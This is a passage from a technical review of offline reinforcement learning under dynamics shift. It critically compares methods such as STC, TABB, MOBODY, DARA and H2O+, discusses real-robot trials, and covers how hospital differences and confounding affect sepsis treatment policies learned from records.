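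More target data can also reverse the ranking. On Walker2d with shortened legs and 5,000 target transitions, STC led with a score of 56.7, compared with 31.5 for plain mixing. With 100,000 transitions, STC scored 67.4, below plain mixing at 75.6 and DARA at 79.1. An online version of STC, which can keep collecting target data, roughly tied with PAR over 12 tasks.

The most useful ablation sets $\lambda$ to 0, which rejects every correction but leaves the rest of STC unchanged. Performance was poor in both tasks tested, so the corrections contribute. The size of the reward adjustment mattered less. The corrected actions are also distributed more like those in the target log, but this is weak evidence that the corrections are right, because a model trained to output the target log's actions would produce that pattern even if many individual corrections were wrong.

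### Comparing the value of outcomes

The simulation lemma suggests a different test of a source record, based on the difference in expected next value. A policy's loss depends on this difference, so two outcomes can be interchangeable or lead to very different returns regardless of how alike they look. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Long, 2026) bases its method, TABB, on this idea.

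TABB trains a model to predict the reward $\hat r$ and the next state $\hat s'$ that an action would produce in the target. The model first learns from both logs and then continues on the target log alone. TABB also learns a value function $V$ from target data only. For each source record, it then calculates the mismatch between two Bellman targets:

$$\text{TBM} = \left|\left(r + \gamma V(s')\right) - \left(\hat r + \gamma V(\hat s')\right)\right|$$

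TABB weights each source record in the backup in proportion to $e^{-\text{TBM}}$. If the rewards agree but the recorded next state has a value of 50 and the predicted one has a value of 45, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the mismatch is 4.95, and the record gets less than a hundredth of the weight of a perfect match. If the two next states were just as far apart but both had a value of 50, the record would keep its full weight. TABB uses source data only to learn the Q-values, and it fits $V$ and trains the policy on target records alone.

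To test the mismatch score, Liu and Long took 10,000 source records and repeated each action from the same state in the target simulator. They used the resulting true outcomes only for evaluation. On the two tasks examined, records with a higher predicted mismatch also had a higher true mismatch. OTDF's distance predicted the true mismatch poorly, and on Walker2d the true mismatch fell as the distance rose. The test supports the predicted outcomes more than the values, because the paper's definition of true mismatch uses the same $V$. Since $V$ comes from 5,000 transitions, its values for states outside those few episodes are guesses.

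With 5,000 target transitions and five runs per task, TABB averaged 48.7 over 12 walking tasks, compared with 37.6 for MOBODY, the next-best method, and 27.2 for plain mixing. TABB scored lower than OTDF or MOBODY on three tasks and tied with DROCO at 8.2 on Hopper with five times the friction, where no method worked. More than half of its lead over MOBODY came from two tasks, Hopper with a larger head and Ant with high friction. On eight tasks with the simulated hand, TABB averaged 56.7, compared with 37.6 for plain mixing.

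The ablation suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. One variant keeps the mismatch weights but also trains the policy on source actions.

| Task | Plain mixing | Weights, policy trained on both logs | Full TABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, changed body | 38.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted joint | 12.3 | 9.3 | 41.7 |
| Walker2d, changed body | 23.0 | 28.3 | 43.4 |
| Hopper, restricted joints | 58.7 | 23.4 | 64.6 |

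On the last three tasks, the weights gave little or no benefit until the policy also stopped imitating source actions. On Ant, imitation did no harm. Stopping the policy from imitating source actions therefore seems to matter at least as much as the mismatch score. No experiment does this while weighting all source records equally.

It is also unclear how much TABB uses the source log. On HalfCheetah with a changed body and medium target data, it scored 44.0 whether the source log was medium, medium-replay or medium-expert. When expert data replaced the medium target data, its scores rose to between 46 and 60, while those of plain mixing fell below 9. This pattern would be expected from a policy that learns mainly from the target log. The paper does not include a run on the target log alone, which would show how much the source log contributes.

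### Learning a model of the target

Guo and colleagues base MOBODY on the argument that data selection and reward penalties both train the policy mostly where the source and target dynamics match, although the best behaviour for the target may lie elsewhere. In low gravity, for example, long leaps may be the fastest way to move. The leaps in the source data all have the wrong outcomes for low gravity, so a filter would remove them and leave the shuffling steps.

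The objection is sound, but the discarded records were not necessarily useful as they stood, because they show what a leap does in normal gravity. To benefit from them, an algorithm has to predict what the same leap would do in the target environment, with only five episodes of target data to learn from.

MOBODY assumes that the environments share most of their structure and differ in what each action accomplishes. A shared encoder turns the state into a vector $z_s$. Each environment has its own action encoder, $\psi_{\text{src}}$ or $\psi_{\text{trg}}$, and a shared network $\phi_T$ converts the result into the next state:

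$$\hat s' = \phi_T\left(z_s + \psi_{\text{trg}}(z_s, a)\right)$$

The same equation with $\psi_{\text{src}}$ predicts the source. Source records can thus teach the shared parts how robots move, while the target log mainly has to teach one action encoder. Three losses train the model:

- The transition loss is the squared error of the predicted next state.
- The encoder loss pulls $z_s + \psi(z_s,a)$ towards the encoding of the real next state.
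- The cycle loss sets the action term to zero and requires $\phi_T$ to return the original state.

MOBODY's trained model generates new target transitions, with a penalty for uncertainty like MOPO's, based on how much seven copies of the model disagree. The policy learns from these transitions, the target log and the source log. MOBODY still applies DARA's reward correction to the source log. Its policy also imitates logged actions, with more weight on those whose estimated value in the target is high.

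The main tests cover 32 tasks with altered gravity or friction, each with 5,000 target transitions and three runs. The table averages results over eight tasks for each size of change. REAG was the strongest competing method. It uses a sequence model, which predicts actions from the preceding states and actions and a desired return, and it adjusts the returns in the source data to suit the target. TAF-DT also uses a sequence model.

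| Gravity or friction multiplied by | Plain mixing (IQL) | DARA | REAG | MOBODY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 43.6 |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 32.8 | 27.2 | 42.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |

MOBODY gained most over plain mixing under the most extreme shifts, which fits the argument about good behaviour in shifted regions. SRPO, which adjusts rewards to steer the policy towards states that good policies visit, beat it in some settings. On HalfCheetah with half the friction, SRPO scored 109.2 and MOBODY 69.5. On Hopper with half the gravity, SRPO scored 67.1 and MOBODY 33.6. Guo and colleagues describe the gaps in such cases as under 1.7%, but their own scores show much larger ones. With five times normal gravity, no method scored above 10 on Hopper.

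On Walker2d, the full method averaged 50.8 over eight tasks. The average fell to 34.0 with an ordinary dynamics model trained on target data, to 33.5 without the cycle loss, and to 32.8 with unweighted instead of weighted imitation. In a separate comparison, adding generated transitions brought large gains with either of two imitation rules, while changing the rule without adding them brought little gain. The generated data are therefore the main source of improvement, but they help much less without a suitable constraint on the policy.

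Direct measurements of the model's error are less impressive. On three of four tasks, the model had lower error than models trained in three simpler ways, but the difference was clear on only one. On the fourth, Walker2d with half the gravity, a model trained on the merged logs was slightly more accurate. All four tasks used halved gravity or friction, so the measurements do not show whether the model is accurate under the extreme shifts where MOBODY gained most. CompFlow, which uses a generative technique called flow matching, can reduce the shortage of target data because it lets the learner collect more.

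### Whether the scores are comparable

Each of these papers concludes that its own method is best. The table gives the average normalised score per task in each paper's main experiments. A dash means the method was not included, and the last column shows the paper's own method.

| Experiment | Tasks | Target data | Plain mixing | DARA | BOSA | IGDF | OTDF | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
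| DVDF, joints and body shape | 40 | A tenth of D4RL | 49.0 | 49.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 50.7 | 58.4 or 58.8 |
| STC, gravity and body shape | 24 | 5,000 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 34.1 | 43.6 |
| STC, friction | 12 | 5,000 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.1 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 56.3 |
| MOBODY, gravity and friction | 32 | 5,000 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | – | – | 44.6 |
| TABB, walking robots | 12 | 5,000 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 | – | 35.4 | 48.7 |

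The new methods cannot be ranked by comparing scores from different rows, because the tasks differ. DVDF's main tests also run in the opposite direction from the others, with the standard robot as the target. Within rows, DARA never did clearly better than plain mixing, and BOSA always did worse. Guo and colleagues suspect that 5,000 transitions are too few for BOSA's model of the target. OTDF clearly beat IGDF in STC's gravity and body-shape tests but scored about the same elsewhere.

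Some papers reran older methods under shared conditions. Yan and colleagues tested six competing methods with the same data, number of runs and training steps. DVDF's tests used the published code for IGDF and OTDF, and the DVDF paper shares one author with IGDF and three with OTDF, which makes a careless implementation less likely. Liu and Long appear to have copied some scores. Their results for IQL, DARA, BOSA, SRPO and MOBODY at five times the friction match those in the MOBODY paper after rounding, including the standard deviations. Yet the MOBODY paper used three runs, and theirs reports five. None of the four papers compares DVDF, STC, TABB and MOBODY together.

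STC and MOBODY can be compared indirectly, because their papers share eight tasks with halved gravity or friction and medium data in both logs. MOBODY averaged 51.5 on these and STC 49.8, while plain mixing averaged 41.4 in MOBODY's paper and 39.3 in STC's. Both methods gained about ten points over plain mixing, so these results don't show which is better. An older method's score on the same eight tasks can also depend on who runs it.

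| Task | IQL, STC paper | IQL, MOBODY paper | SRPO, STC paper | SRPO, MOBODY paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half gravity | 11.2 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 67.1 |
| Walker2d, half gravity | 28.1 | 42.1 | 21.4 | 56.3 |
| HalfCheetah, half friction | 69.7 | 69.8 | 66.7 | 109.2 |
| Walker2d, half friction | 72.6 | 66.3 | 67.5 | −0.2 |
| Ant, half friction | 58.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 6.6 |

The IQL scores mostly agree, so the tasks and scales are probably the same. The SRPO scores differ by up to 68 points in both directions. Yan and colleagues found no official code for SRPO and wrote their own version from its description, which may explain the disagreement. SRPO's position in a ranking therefore depends as much on the implementation as on the idea.

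Differences in tuning also make the scores harder to compare. STC's score for each environment is the best of up to four settings, chosen by performance in the target, while IQL, DARA and BOSA had one fixed setting each. Given STC's typical spread between runs, picking the best of four five-run averages would add roughly 3 points even if the settings were equally good. That is much less than STC's 15-point lead over plain mixing in the gravity and body-shape tests, but about as large as its lead in the friction tests. DVDF used the same two settings everywhere, which is fairer, but its designers also chose them using target scores on four tasks.

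The published scores for the plain-mixing baseline may be too low. When Won and colleagues reran IQL for their work on RIFT, using the better of two settings for each task, they got much higher scores, although differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

The small target log makes these results harder to interpret. STC uses the same 5,000 transitions to train its inverse, forward and reward models and then its policy. The forward model is meant to check the inverse model, but both are trained on the same five episodes and may share the same mistakes. TABB evaluates source records with a value function trained on the same data as its policy. None of the main comparisons includes a policy trained on the target log alone, a baseline that Liu and colleagues included for DARA. The scores therefore show that the new methods use the merged data better than plain mixing does, but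 not how often the source data helped.

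## Trials on real robots

On a real robot, nobody knows the exact size of a dynamics shift. The training data may come from a simulator, another robot of the same model, or the same robot a few months earlier, and in each case the robot that runs the policy will respond a little differently to the same actions.

### Why a robot's log goes out of date

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) lists many of the physical causes. Some change the robot's dynamics, while others change only its sensor readings. The table adds payloads and replaced parts to the paper's list.

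| Cause | What happens | Dynamics | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated contact and friction | Soft fingertips or carpet behave differently from the simulator's rigid bodies | Change | Same |
| Delayed or rounded commands | The motor carries out an older or coarser command | Change | Same |
| Falling battery voltage | The same command produces less torque | Change | Same |
| Heat | Motors respond differently and sensors drift | Change | Change |
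| Wear | Friction in the joints changes | Change | Same |
| Payload | Mass and balance change | Change | Same |
| Replaced part | A new motor responds differently, or a new camera has a different view | Depends on the part | Depends on the part |
| Another unit of the same model | Motors, friction and calibration differ slightly | Change | Often change |
| Dust, noise or late camera images | The same physical state looks different | Same | Change |

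A sensor problem can look like a dynamics shift in the data. In the Gürtler study, camera images reached the robot 100 to 200 milliseconds late. A cube sliding at 20 centimetres per second moves 3 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, which is more than the 2-centimetre error allowed for a successful push.

A delay in carrying out an action changes the dynamics, because the next state then depends partly on the previous action. If the log leaves out the previous action, the same recorded state and action can have several outcomes. Gürtler and colleagues therefore included the previous action in each observation, along with the delay of the camera images.

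### A load that the log does not record

A payload has a similar effect, but the robot often has no sensor for it. Suppose a 12-kilogram robot pushes itself forward with a force of 24 newtons. Ignoring friction, it gains 4 centimetres per second of speed in a fiftieth of a second. With a 4-kilogram load on its back, it gains only 3. If the log does not record the load $m$, the algorithm learns a mixture of the two outcomes:

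$$\hat T'(s'|s,a) = \sum_m p(m|s,a)\, T_m(s'|s,a)$$

Here $T_m$ is the robot's dynamics with load $m$, and $p(m|s,a)$ is the share of the records for that state and action in which the robot carried load $m$. If the robot carried the load in half of those records, the average predicted gain is 3.5 centimetres per second, which is wrong both with and without the load. A robot that later works fully loaded all day faces a dynamics shift, even though the physics of each load has not changed.

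The mixture also depends on the behaviour policy. If an operator pushes harder when the robot is loaded, most of the hard pushes in the log moved a heavy robot, so hard pushes seem less effective than they would be on an empty robot. Linial and colleagues created this hidden confounding in simulation.

A policy can partly solve the problem by using its recent history, as AugWM does. For example, a loaded robot speeds up less than expected, so its recent motion gives evidence of the load. Another approach uses the hidden variables only during training. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, trains two policies together in a simulator with randomly varied physics. The teacher receives simulator variables that a real robot cannot measure, while the student uses only the robot's own sensors.

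### DARA on a four-legged robot

Liu and colleagues tested DARA on hardware by transferring policies from a simulator to a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. They collected one or two million steps in the simulator and 30,000 steps on the real robot, which walked over changing terrain under five behaviour policies. The real robot could not measure its position, so its log had no rewards. They used the log only to train the classifiers behind DARA's reward correction. They then trained one policy on the corrected simulator data and a comparison policy on the same data without the correction.

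The score was the average distance covered in an episode of 300 steps. The table gives the results on real ground with steps and other obstacles. "Medium-replay-expert" means equal amounts of medium-replay and expert data.

| Method | Simulator data | Without correction | With DARA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Medium | 0.85 m | 1.35 m | 59% |
| BCQ | Medium-expert | 1.15 m | 1.41 m | 23% |
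| BCQ | Medium-replay-expert | 1.27 m | 1.55 m | 22% |
| CQL | Medium | 0.92 m | 1.40 m | 52% |
| CQL | Medium-expert | 0.77 m | 1.32 m | 71% |

Liu and colleagues report average gains of 25.9% for BCQ and 30.9% for CQL, which are lower than most of the gains in the table. These averages match the distances only if they include all four datasets, with each missing result counted as a gain of zero. Over only the datasets with results, the average gain is 34% for BCQ and 62% for CQL.

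On flat ground, the correction made almost no difference to CQL, whose distance went from 1.80 to 1.82 metres with medium data and from 2.03 to 2.02 with medium-expert data. BCQ improved from 2.16 to 2.47 metres with medium-expert data. MOPO did not learn to walk with or without the correction, and neither did BCQ with medium-replay data. For CQL, DARA therefore recovered little of any performance lost to the simulator's errors on flat ground. CQL gained from DARA when the terrain changed as well, so the results on obstructed ground reflect both simulator error and the change of terrain.

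All five comparisons on obstructed ground favour DARA, which makes a chance result less likely. But the tables give only average distances, without the number of episodes or a measure of spread. The differences are also small in absolute terms, between 0.26 and 0.55 metres, which is about two to four times the maximum length of the robot's built-in foot movement (0.14 metres). If there were only a few episodes, a few stumbles could change these averages a lot.

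The trial also has no policy trained on the real log. The log has no rewards, which ruled out ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but behaviour cloning doesn't need them. Comparison with a policy that imitated the 30,000 real steps would have shown whether the simulator data were useful at all. The distances covered by the five behaviour policies would also have been a useful comparison.

Some of the robustness came from sources other than DARA. Liu and colleagues trained the behaviour policies with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics so that a policy learns to work under a range of conditions. For example, they varied motor strength by 20% either way and delays from 0 to 40 milliseconds. The policies also adjusted a hand-designed walking movement instead of commanding motor torques directly. DARA's benefit might be larger or smaller for a policy without these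 features.

### H2O and a robot on two wheels

H2O, the 2022 method that combines a log with a simulator, is offline only with respect to the real robot, since the policy can try as many actions as it likes in the simulator. Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *H2O+*, describe how it treats the two kinds of data:

1. Two classifiers estimate the ratio $T/T'$ for each simulated transition, as in DARC. Here $T$ is the real dynamics and $T'$ the simulator's.
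2. H2O multiplies the error in the transition's Bellman backup by this ratio. A transition that is three times as likely in the simulator as in reality gets a third of the normal weight.
3. An extra term, adapted from CQL, lowers Q-values where the simulator seems inaccurate and raises them for the states and actions in the real log.

The extra term, which training makes as small as possible along with the backup errors, is

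$$\log \sum_{s,a} \omega(s,a)\, e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $D$ is the real log. The weight $\omega(s,a)$ is proportional to the estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence between the simulated and real dynamics, so a high Q-value costs more where the two differ more.

H2O was tested on a robot that balances on two wheels at the ends of its legs. The simulator did not reproduce the motors' dead zones (ranges of small commands that produce no movement) or the sliding friction of the wheels. The real-world data consisted of 100,000 transitions recorded while a person controlled the robot. In the standing-still task, the robot became steady after 11 seconds with H2O. With CQL, trained only on the real-world data, it hit the ground and went out of control within 12 seconds. Policies from DARC and soft actor-critic, trained in the simulator, failed almost immediately.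 In a task with a target speed of 0.2 metres per second, the robot stayed close to the target with H2O but went nearly twice as fast with CQL.

Niu and colleagues later ran the same two tasks with a much smaller log, and this time H2O failed. The log had 16,588 transitions for each task, or about 90 seconds of human control. The robot weighed about 12 kilograms and stood on a furry carpet, which could sag under its wheels.

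| Method | Data used | Standing still | Driving forward at 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Simulator | Fell within 3 s | Fell within 4 s |
| DARC | Simulator, corrected with the real log | Fell within 3 s | Fell within 4 s |
| H2O | Both | Fell within 3 s | Fell within 4 s |
| IQL | Real log | Balanced for over 30 s, with swings of up to 1.6 m | Balanced but moved backwards |
| H2O+ | Both | Balanced for over 30 s, within 0.2 m | Followed the target speed |

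H2O+ is the paper's new method. It drops H2O's extra term and learns a value function $V$ from the real log, as IQL does. Its backup then mixes that function with the ordinary estimate:

$$r + \gamma\left[\lambda V(s') + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a') - \beta\log\pi(a'|s')\right]\right]$$

The last term rewards randomness in the policy, which encourages it to try more actions in the simulator. Niu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so the real value function has only a mild influence. Simulated transitions keep the weight $T/T'$. This weight mattered more than the real value function in a test on HalfCheetah with doubled gravity in the flawed simulator. Removing the weight lowered the return from 6,861 to 5,579, while setting $\lambda$ to 0 lowered it only to 6,738.

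Niu and colleagues argue that H2O is too pessimistic and that its estimate of the dynamics gap is unreliable. The smaller log is another plausible reason for its failure, because the classifiers had only a sixth as many real transitions to learn from. Testing H2O on the same carpet with logs of both sizes would help separate these explanations.

Unlike the trial of DARA, both trials include policies trained on the real log alone. The comparison between IQL and H2O+ is the most informative, since both learn $V$ from real data in the same way. It suggests that simulator data helped, although H2O+ also trains its policy differently. Niu and colleagues also made the simulator less accurate by reducing the mass in it, and H2O+ still did better than the other methods. But they present the robot's behaviour mainly as curves of position and speed, not as success rates over many attempts.

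The second trial also shows that simulated comparisons can be misleading. The table gives average returns on D4RL's medium-replay data, with the standard simulator treated as the real environment and a range of altered simulators used for training.

| Simulated robot | IQL | H2O | H2O+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,207 | 6,573 | 6,947 |
| Walker2d | 3,390 | 2,738 | 3,596 |

On HalfCheetah, H2O beat IQL and came within about 5% of H2O+. On the real robot, however, H2O fell over while the other two kept their balance. The ranking on Walker2d matches the one on the robot. Walker2d may be a better guide to a balancing robot than HalfCheetah because its episodes end when the walker falls, whereas HalfCheetah can continue after a stumble. The robot's dataset was also much smaller than the D4RL datasets, so physics alone does not explain why the robot and HalfCheetah rankings differ.

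### The same policies in simulation and reality

Gürtler and colleagues used TriFinger, a robot with three arms that handles a cube inside a closed arena. The two tasks were to push the cube to a target position and to lift and turn it to match a target pose. The researchers trained expert policies in one simulator, then ran them in a second simulator and on six real robots to collect matching datasets. The real-robot datasets contain 16 hours of pushing (2.8 million transitions) and 20 hours of lifting (3.6 million transitions).

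The table shows percentage success rates on the expert data. Each offline policy ran in the environment where its data was collected. CRR and AWAC imitate logged actions and give more weight to those with high estimated values, much like the last step of IQL.

| Task | Expert that made the log | Behaviour cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, simulated | 95 | 83 | 94 | 92 | 88 | 3 |
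| Push, real | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| Lift, simulated | 87 | 64 | 80 | 75 | 47 | 0 |
| Lift, real | 66 | 27 | 57 | 24 | 29 | 0 |

The expert is one fixed policy tested in two environments, the same comparison as in the simulation lemma. It scored lower on the real robots than in simulation, by 3 points in pushing and 21 in lifting. A typical policy would probably lose more, because the researchers chose the expert as the best of 20 trained policies they had tried on the real robots. Lifting is more sensitive to the change because the robot has to hold the cube with soft fingertips, and dropping it usually loses all the episode's progress.

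The offline policies were trained on data from the environment in which they ran, so they did not face a deliberate dynamics shift. Their scores instead show whether real data is harder for offline methods to learn from. It was for AWAC, which reached 86% of the expert's success rate in simulated lifting but only 36% in real lifting. CRR dropped much less, from 92% to 86%. The larger gap on real robots that Gürtler and colleagues describe therefore depends strongly on the method.

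They also tested whether noisy sensors and commands could explain the gap. They added noise to the simulator at up to twice the level measured on the real robots, collected new data and trained new policies. Performance fell only slowly as the noise increased. The simulator already included delays, so the researchers think the remaining causes are probably complex contacts and slight bending of the fingertips and arms. They inferred this by elimination and did not vary either factor in an experiment.

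Tuning in the simulator helped some methods more than others. When the researchers chose settings by their results in simulated lifting, IQL's success rate on expert data rose from 47% to 80% in simulation and from 29% to 48% on the real robots. CRR's rate rose from 80% to 84% in simulation but fell from 57% to 54% on the real robots, a drop well within the variation between training runs.

### A robot that supplied no data

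In the same study, Gürtler and colleagues tested transfer between robots by taking the policies trained on real expert data and running them on a seventh robot that had not been used to collect the data.

| Task and robots | Behaviour cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, main evaluation | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| Push, new robot | 80 | 91 | 84 | 83 | 61 |
| Lift, main evaluation | 27 | 57 | 24 | 29 | 0 |
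| Lift, new robot | 29 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 0 |

Policies did at least as well on the new robot in nine of the ten comparisons. Gürtler and colleagues conclude that the datasets cover enough variation between robots for policies to work on a new one.

That is good evidence for pooling data from several well-maintained units. It is weaker evidence of how a policy trained on one robot would perform on another, because data from six robots already include a range of motors and joints. The cluster also ran regular self-tests on its robots, so a badly worn machine would have been unlikely to stay in use. A test on a single new robot cannot show how often a unit falls outside the range of the other six.

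### New tasks on an unchanged robot

Some hardware studies use the word "transfer" for changes that do not alter the dynamics. In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) used a Franka robot arm to test behaviour cloning, AWAC, IQL and MOReL, which learns a model of the dynamics. The study used more than 800 robot hours and 6,500 trajectories, about 3,000 for training and the rest for testing. The arm reached for positions and slid, lifted or moved a heavy glass lid.

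In one experiment, the researchers removed all the sliding records in which the lid started in the middle of the table, then tested the policies from there. AWAC scored 0.830 without those records and 0.813 with them, while behaviour cloning scored 0.764 and 0.791. In another, the goal moved during the episode, although it had stayed still in the training data. The offline methods mostly followed the moving goal, while behaviour cloning got stuck on several paths. Both experiments test state-action shift, because the arm, the lid and the table were the same throughout.

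The researchers also reused data from one task for another. IQL scored 0.601 on picking up and placing the lid when trained on data from that task, but 0.842 when trained on sliding and lifting data instead. Each score is an average of 12 attempts, and the difference is more than three times its standard error. The policies trained on sliding data were better at grasping the lid. But a policy trained on only sliding data scored 0.258 at lifting, compared with 0.880 for one trained on lifting data.

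These results show that data from another task can be valuable or nearly useless on a real robot. They do not show what would happen if the arm's joints wore out or somebody replaced the gripper. A study that changed the arm, the camera and the object together would not show how much of the performance loss came from the arm's dynamics.

### How to measure the effect of a shift on hardware

Hardware trials expose a policy to conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as a sagging carpet or a bending fingertip. They can also show that a seemingly small weakness makes a policy unusable. For example, some of the policies that Zhou and colleagues tested made the arm crash violently, which a low simulated score would not necessarily have predicted.

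The main practical limit is the number of runs. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026), a study of walking control but not of offline learning, tested each controller on a Unitree GO2 robot in two runs of 10,000 steps (200 seconds) each. This gives thousands of motor measurements, but steps from the same run share a battery charge, a surface and a starting position, so they cannot replace independent runs.

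Comparing policies by success rate takes many attempts. If two policies succeed about 60% of the time and their rates differ by 10 percentage points, each policy needs about 190 episodes for the difference to be twice its standard error. With TriFinger's 30-second lifting episodes, that is roughly an hour and a half of robot time per policy, not counting resets or repeated training runs. A study with 12 attempts per policy can detect only much larger differences.

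Measuring the shift is even harder. In a simulator, researchers can repeat a recorded action from the same state under the target dynamics, as Liu and Long did. They cannot return a real robot to exactly the same posture, speed and motor temperature. Classifiers and learned models can therefore only estimate the difference in dynamics, and they may register a sensor fault as a change in the robot.

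An experiment could avoid some of these problems by changing one known thing. Researchers could collect logs from one robot with and without a 2-kilogram load, then train policies on the unloaded log, on a small loaded log and on both, with and without a correction. They would then test every policy on the loaded robot. Comparing the results with those of the policy trained only on the small loaded log would show whether the unloaded data helped, and comparing them with those of a policy trained on a large loaded log would show how much room for improvement remained. The researchers would also need to alternate between policies from run to run. Otherwise, a policy tested on a full battery could look better than an equally good one tested later on a lower charge.

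## Evidence from patient records

Researchers cannot compare unproven treatment policies by trying them on patients, as they can with policies on a robot. Most clinical studies therefore use old hospital records twice, first to train a policy and then to estimate how well it would have done. Both steps depend on the dynamics of the hospital that kept the records.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, an infection that leads to organ failure. Every few hours, doctors choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The state is the patient's recorded condition, the action is the choice of doses, and the reward usually depends on survival.

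### Why hospitals differ

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used four collections of US records to study when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. All the patients had septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, and were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor.

| | California (training) | Boston (MIMIC-IV) | Across the US (eICU) | Pittsburgh system (UPMC) |
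|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5 | 1 | 208 | 18 |
| Patients | 3,608 | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| Median lactate at onset, mmol/L | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Received vasopressin | 25% | 48% | 20% | 24% |
| On a ventilator at onset | 19% | 1% | 8% | 57% |
| Died in hospital | 44% | 38% | 28% | 43% |

The patients differed in how ill they were. Lactate, which tends to rise in severe shock, was highest in Pittsburgh. OVISS had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, so two patients with the same recorded state can respond differently. A hospital with more patients of one kind will therefore have different average outcomes for the same state and action. If the recorded state contained everything that affects a patient's response, a different mix of patients would only make some states more common.

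Local protocols affect who gets a drug and when. Doctors in Pittsburgh typically added vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while those in California added it at 0.14. A protocol is part of the behaviour policy, so changing it would not change the dynamics if the state were complete.

Drugs and equipment change the dynamics more directly. The AI Clinician, a sepsis system from 2018, converts doses of five different vasopressors into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. If two hospitals prefer different drugs, the same recorded action can then have different effects at each. Different ventilator models cause the same problem if the record shows only that the patient was on a ventilator.

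Practice also changes over time within a hospital. The Boston records behind the AI Clinician date from 2001 to 2012, and a policy learned from them would treat patients whose other care has since changed. South Korea's 2018 update to its stroke guideline standardised drug treatment, so *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of stroke treatment, used only later admissions in its main analysis.

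Finally, hospitals measure and record things differently. In the table, 7% of the Boston patients in OVISS were on a ventilator at any point, compared with 55% of the sepsis patients in the AI Clinician's older Boston records. The researchers probably extracted the data differently, since such a large change in care is less likely. The AI Clinician's designers also found more than 10,000 free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in a national database, and they excluded 331 of its 459 intensive care units for having too little data.

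### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Unrecorded causes can make the learned dynamics wrong even within one hospital, as Linial and colleagues illustrated with a two-treatment example in their work on B4MRL. A second hospital with a different protocol complicates this further. Suppose half of Hospital A's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill, but the records omit severity. A drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The doctors can see who is severely ill, and give the drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Hospital B has the same kinds of patients and the same drug, but under its protocol, half of each group gets the drug.

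| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's records | 63% | 76% |
| Hospital B's records | 75% | 60% |
| If everyone received the same treatment | 75% | 60% |

In Hospital A's records, the drug appears to do harm because most of the patients who received it were severely ill. An algorithm trained on these records learns to withhold the drug and predicts that 76% of patients will recover without it. In fact, only 60% would recover, compared with 69.5% under the doctors' current practice.

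With $u$ for the unrecorded severity, the learned dynamics are

$$\hat T'(s'|s,a) = \sum_u p(u|s,a)\,T(s'|s,a,u), \qquad p(u|s,a) \propto p(u|s)\,\pi_b(a|s,u)$$

This is the same kind of mixture that arises for a robot with an unrecorded load. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ appears in the second expression, so the dynamics that the algorithm learns depend on the hospital's treatment protocol.

A difference in protocol can also look like a dynamics shift. Patients in the two hospitals respond identically, but a classifier trained on both sets of records would learn that recovery with the drug is more common in Hospital B. If Hospital B were the source and Hospital A the target, a method that reweighted or rewrote B's records to match A's would make accurate estimates misleading.

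### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using data collected under another policy. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen.

Suppose we want the value of policy $\pi$ in the target hospital, with dynamics $T$, but have records of behaviour policy $\pi_b$ in the source hospital, with dynamics $T'$. If patients start in the same mix of states, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ in the setting we care about, divided by its probability in the setting that produced the records, is

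$$\frac{P(\tau)}{P'(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)} \;\times\; \prod_t \frac{T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{T'(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}$$

The usual estimator keeps the policy ratios and drops the dynamics ratios:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i|s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i|s_t^i)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of patient $i$. Dropping the second product is correct if the policy will run in the hospital that supplied the records, because every dynamics ratio is then 1. If the policy will run in a different hospital, $\hat V$ still estimates its value in the source hospital.

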